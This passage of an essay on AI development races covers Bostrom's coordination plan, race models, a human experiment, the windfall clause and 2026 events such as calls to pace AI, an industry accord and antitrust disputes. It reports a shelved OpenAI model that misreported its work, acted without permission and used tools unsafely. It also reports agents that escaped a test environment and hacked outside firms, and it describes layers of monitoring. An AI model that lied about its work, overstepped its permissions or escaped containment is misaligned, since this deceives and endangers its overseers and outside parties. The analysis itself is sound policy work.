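Unlike Tan, Fudenberg and Koh find that greater danger favours restraint. They disagree about whether one company's waiting makes anyone safer. Tan assumes that the rival will accelerate, so waiting achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that holds back keeps everyone safe at least until its rival catches up. Catching up takes longer when the lead is larger, so Tan's assumption is nearly right for a company with a one-week lead but poor for one with a two-year lead.

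### People playing the race

These models describe players who calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how real people played. The Future of Life Institute, which had hosted Bostrom's talk, funded an empirical study by Han of this kind of competition.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them to play competing companies. In every round a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and players who tied shared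 the prize. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. If both choose Safe throughout a nine-round race, each earns 59 units. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and, even in the 90 per cent group, runs only a 10 per cent risk, so can expect about 99 units. If both choose Unsafe throughout, each can expect only about 7 units in that group.

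Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses before collecting the data: that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90 per cent as with 60. (The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.)

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from the second round onwards. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. For a player who was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

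The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, about falling behind, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Since the researchers found these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

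Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies also have boards, safety staff and regulators, and their reputations last longer than the game's nine rounds. A game like this can show that ordinary people respond to a reckless rival by being reckless themselves, even when they have no particular taste for risk, but it cannot show how often companies do the same. The kind of player also seems to matter. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as the players, found that the models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's.

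### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI, which was in a close race, dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the decision followed internal tests. The model could do more difficult tasks without help than its predecessors could, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and Ray (2026) quoted its explanation in the headline *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

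OpenAI had little or no lead at the time, since Anthropic's and SpaceX's best models were about as good as its own, but it still did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. So close competition does not always remove the option to pause, at least for ordinary product releases.

The case is weaker evidence against what Bostrom feared, because his example was a leader that stops making its system smarter for six months. OpenAI's customers waited two months at most for a better model, and they had plenty to use in the meantime. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the news. OpenAI also kept developing models. According to Zeff, it turned to making future models safer and expected them to be even more capable.

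OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work and uses their accounts without asking. The decision would be harder if customers loved a model and only the safety team distrusted it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman and Amodei had joined other industry leaders that same month in calling for slower development. Releasing a model that had failed its safety tests within weeks of that call would have been embarrassing, and a company under less scrutiny might have decided differently.

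An earlier episode at the same company supports the opposite conclusion. In 2024 several prominent safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories, among them members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. They worried that commercial deadlines were taking priority over safety, and Tan cites their departure as evidence that competition weakens precautions. The resignations show what insiders believed, but they don't document OpenAI releasing a model that had failed a test. Still, the researchers gave up good jobs over their concerns, and they knew more than outsiders about what the company was leaving undone.

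Even a real pause by one company might not help much. In Gan's main calculation, one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two choose their own pace. Those two cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would bring.

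## The proposal to be open now and coordinate later, and what became of it

If one laboratory's pause leaves most of the danger in place, several laboratories have to hold back together. Bostrom outlined a plan for this on his closing slide, headed "What to do?". He recommended "openness for now", named "conditional stabilization" as a desired property, and called for laying the foundations for later collaboration. Trusted leading groups would coordinate their research or, ideally, pool it. They would develop the ability to withhold science and algorithms until sharing was safe, and would credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence.

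### Open at first, closed near the end

In the openness paper, Bostrom explained that how much openness shortens the leader's lead depends on timing. If superintelligence is still far off, today's ideas will probably have spread widely by the final stage whether or not laboratories publish them. Early openness would then shorten the eventual leader's lead only a little, so supporting it need not contradict the rest of the talk. It also lets more people use existing software, reduces duplicated work and helps laboratories hire, because good researchers like to publish.

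In a footnote, Bostrom added that if opening a closed project is easier than closing an open one, a laboratory that starts open gives up a valuable option. Closing may well be harder. Researchers who joined because they could publish may leave when they no longer can. The laboratory also has to notice that the final stage has begun, and Lee Sedol's misjudgement of AlphaGo suggests that even experts may notice late. And the first laboratory to close gains an advantage, because it can still read everyone else's papers.

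The slide has three dots after "conditional stabilization" and doesn't define it. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a policy paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, uses the same phrase to mean, roughly, that the world can and does take drastic steps in time to prevent a catastrophic failure of global coordination that would otherwise occur. It might have to suppress a dangerous technology or watch people much more closely. Such powers are themselves dangerous, which is a good reason to make them conditional. This part of the plan addresses the vulnerable world hypothesis, because a few extra months of safety work would not help if any small group could destroy the world afterwards.

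Pooling research would lengthen the lead. Members of a pool do not need to overtake one another, so only their lead over the best outside group matters. The leading American companies are two or three months apart, and Chinese models trail them by about seven months. If all those companies pooled their work, they would have a lead of about seven months, just enough for the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example. They could also use their combined computers to run a slow but safe system. If they withheld their science and algorithms, outsiders could not use the pool's discoveries to catch up in the meantime, and a promise to share the benefits would give outsiders less reason to try.

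### Why reversible openness is a weak promise

Bostrom admitted a difficulty with this plan. If a laboratory can close at the critical moment, its openness today does not guarantee anyone a share later, yet many people favour openness because they hope it will prevent a monopoly. An irreversible policy of openness would be more convincing, and rivals who expected to benefit fully even if they lost the race would have less motive to put speed before safety. But it would also oblige the leader to publish its algorithms in the last months, when its lead matters most. So the laboratory has to promise to share the benefits of AI rather than its algorithms, and something other than openness has to back up that promise.

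Bostrom suggested cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures, formal or informal pledges of collaboration, and endorsement of the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good. With cross-holdings, each company owns part of its rivals and profits when they succeed, which lowers "enmity" as defined in the 2013 race model. He also suggested a trusted neutral third party that could monitor organisations' progress, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps settle disputes. Monitoring would be useful because a company gains most from secretly going ahead when everyone else is waiting.

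He gave each of these remedies only a few words, and they have obvious weaknesses. A company can sell its shares in a rival, and a minority stake may not change much. Google, for example, invested in Anthropic in 2023, and the two still compete. Shares also offer little protection against someone who controls a superintelligent system and no longer needs to obey company law.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a windfall clause to the 2013 model to calculate how much a promise to share might achieve. Under such a clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies agree in advance to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes.

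When two teams have enmity 1 and the leader is half a point ahead, the leader runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If both have promised to give away half of the prize, and each values a donated prize at 80 per cent of one it keeps, the leader's success is worth 0.9 to the leader instead of 1, and 0.4 to the other team instead of nothing. The other team then has less to gain by overtaking, so the leader can take more precautions, and the risk falls to 10 per cent.

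Bova and colleagues found that firms benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Firms also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. The clause can be written to take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that firms don't wait for one another to sign. But the calculations assume that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The promise would then depend on the company's goodwill.

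### Who counts as trusted

Bostrom did not say on the slide who would decide which groups are trusted. The leading laboratories would presumably choose one another, and anyone they left out would have a reason to hurry. For instance, a pool of only American companies might alarm the Chinese government.

A pool could also bring back the concentration of power that openness was supposed to prevent, since a few organisations would share a long lead and keep their discoveries secret. Bostrom's plan deals with this by having them share influence as well as benefits. Influence is much harder to share than money, because a company that can pay a dividend to a billion people still cannot ask all of them whether to switch on a new system.

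A pool would also have technical drawbacks. Its systems might all share the same flaw, as AIs built from the same open code might, and its members would hear less from outside researchers. The pool could invite some of those researchers in, but it would then have to trust them with its secrets.

### Reception and the Asilomar principles

Little seems to have been written about the talk. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* recommended it without comment. Alexander's notes for Slate Star Codex do not name any speakers. He concluded that the danger of a race calls for regulation within countries and cooperation between them, but he did not mention pooling research or becoming less open later.

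The Asilomar AI Principles attracted much more attention. They are 23 short statements that participants debated at the conference, and the Future of Life Institute published them at the end of January 2017. The principle on race avoidance is that teams should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Another is that AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible. The last is that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity, rather than of one state or organisation.

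These principles have much in common with Bostrom's closing slide, and the last is very close to the one he wanted developers to endorse. His talk may not have influenced them, because the organisers had drawn up a list of candidate principles from earlier reports before anyone arrived, and the ideas were already common among people who worked on AI safety. The principles are also vaguer than his plan and include nothing about pooling research, withholding algorithms or making promises credible.

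Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes". His own table had a calm discussion led by a Harvard philosophy professor, but he heard that others nearly came to blows. The Future of Life Institute continued the debate online. Its index page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, lists posts on whether AI can remain safe while companies race and whether safety may start with collaboration.

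### OpenAI's charter and Bostrom's later work

OpenAI adopted something closer to Bostrom's plan in its charter of April 2018. It was still publishing most of its research, but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. It also worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race without time for adequate precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

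The promise to assist a rival is a pledge of the kind Bostrom suggested, but OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival deserves help and how likely the rival is to succeed. The expectation about publishing proved correct. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training methods, citing both competition and safety. Bostrom wanted a group of laboratories to withhold science and algorithms together. Laboratories did acquire the ability to withhold them, but they have used it mostly against one another.

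In the policy paper with Dafoe and Flynn, whose main version appeared in 2018, Bostrom also argued that everyone should share in the benefits of superintelligence because everyone alive when it arrives bears some of the risk. He proposed a way to do this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), in which private companies build AGI under government rules and people all over the world can buy shares in them. Bostrom thought this more practical than an international laboratory or a government project like the Manhattan Project, especially if little time is left.

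Open investment would extend cross-holdings beyond rival companies by letting the public buy shares too. It would give many people a financial interest in whichever company wins, and foreign governments might feel less need to build a competitor if their citizens owned part of that company. But people who cannot afford shares would get nothing directly, and small shareholders would have almost no say in what the company does.

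In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom again favored slowing down near the end, with a brief pause once developers reach AGI. He warned that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI labs wanted to be able to slow down. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to protect itself.

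A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build tools, as part of an international effort, for slowing AI development in case this ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). This is close to conditional stabilization, since the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

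Events that same month showed how little agreement there is about when "openness for now" should end. According to Willison (2026), an industry letter defended open models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign it, and replied that it had never advocated banning open-weight models but was worried about their use in cyberattacks and biological attacks.

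In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for companies to start slowing down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

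### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about today's most advanced AI models. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

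The companies agreed to establish four layers of controls:

- internal monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. The accord creates no legal requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as industry self-regulation and reported that Amodei called it only "a start".

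The regular meetings and outside auditors somewhat resemble Bostrom's coordination and neutral monitor. However, the auditors check whether a company's own controls work, while Bostrom's monitor would also track each company's progress. The accord does not require companies to pool research, share benefits or wait for one another.

Gan concludes from his model that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before by speeding up. The accord's audits might make laboratories spend more on safety. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75 per cent to 54 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent. The model does not predict how good the audits will be, but a company can pass all four layers of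 checks and still have no more time than before.

### Competition law and China

To a competition lawyer, an agreement to go slower looks like rivals agreeing to hold back a product. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google over their public statements about pacing, which the plaintiffs regard as an illegal agreement to slow development.

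Companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's reply is in the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. Europe's top competition official took the opposite view to Bostrom's on racing, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

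Some of Bostrom's plan may be possible without an exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Gan notes that American authorities judge qualifying joint research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. A joint laboratory for safety research should therefore be easier to defend than an agreement about when to release the next model, but the agreement about timing is the part that would protect a short lead.

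Even a legal agreement among American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down such cooperation despite progress at a summit with President Xi. For now, an American pool seems to be the largest that is politically possible.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

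On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. The government could also block dangerous training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

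This wait resembles the pause in Bostrom's example, though it is shorter than his six months and limits only one way of making progress. A typical leading model stays in front for about seven weeks, which is less than the wait, so a company that waited on its own could easily fall behind. This is a good reason to make the wait a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days and that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent on the news.

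David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had welcomed the September accord, but Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. The charge has some merit. If every company waits equally long, their order stays the same, which benefits the leader, and large companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. But Anthropic is also giving up something its competitors are not. Parekh reported that the company has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, nearly as long as a typical model stays in the lead.
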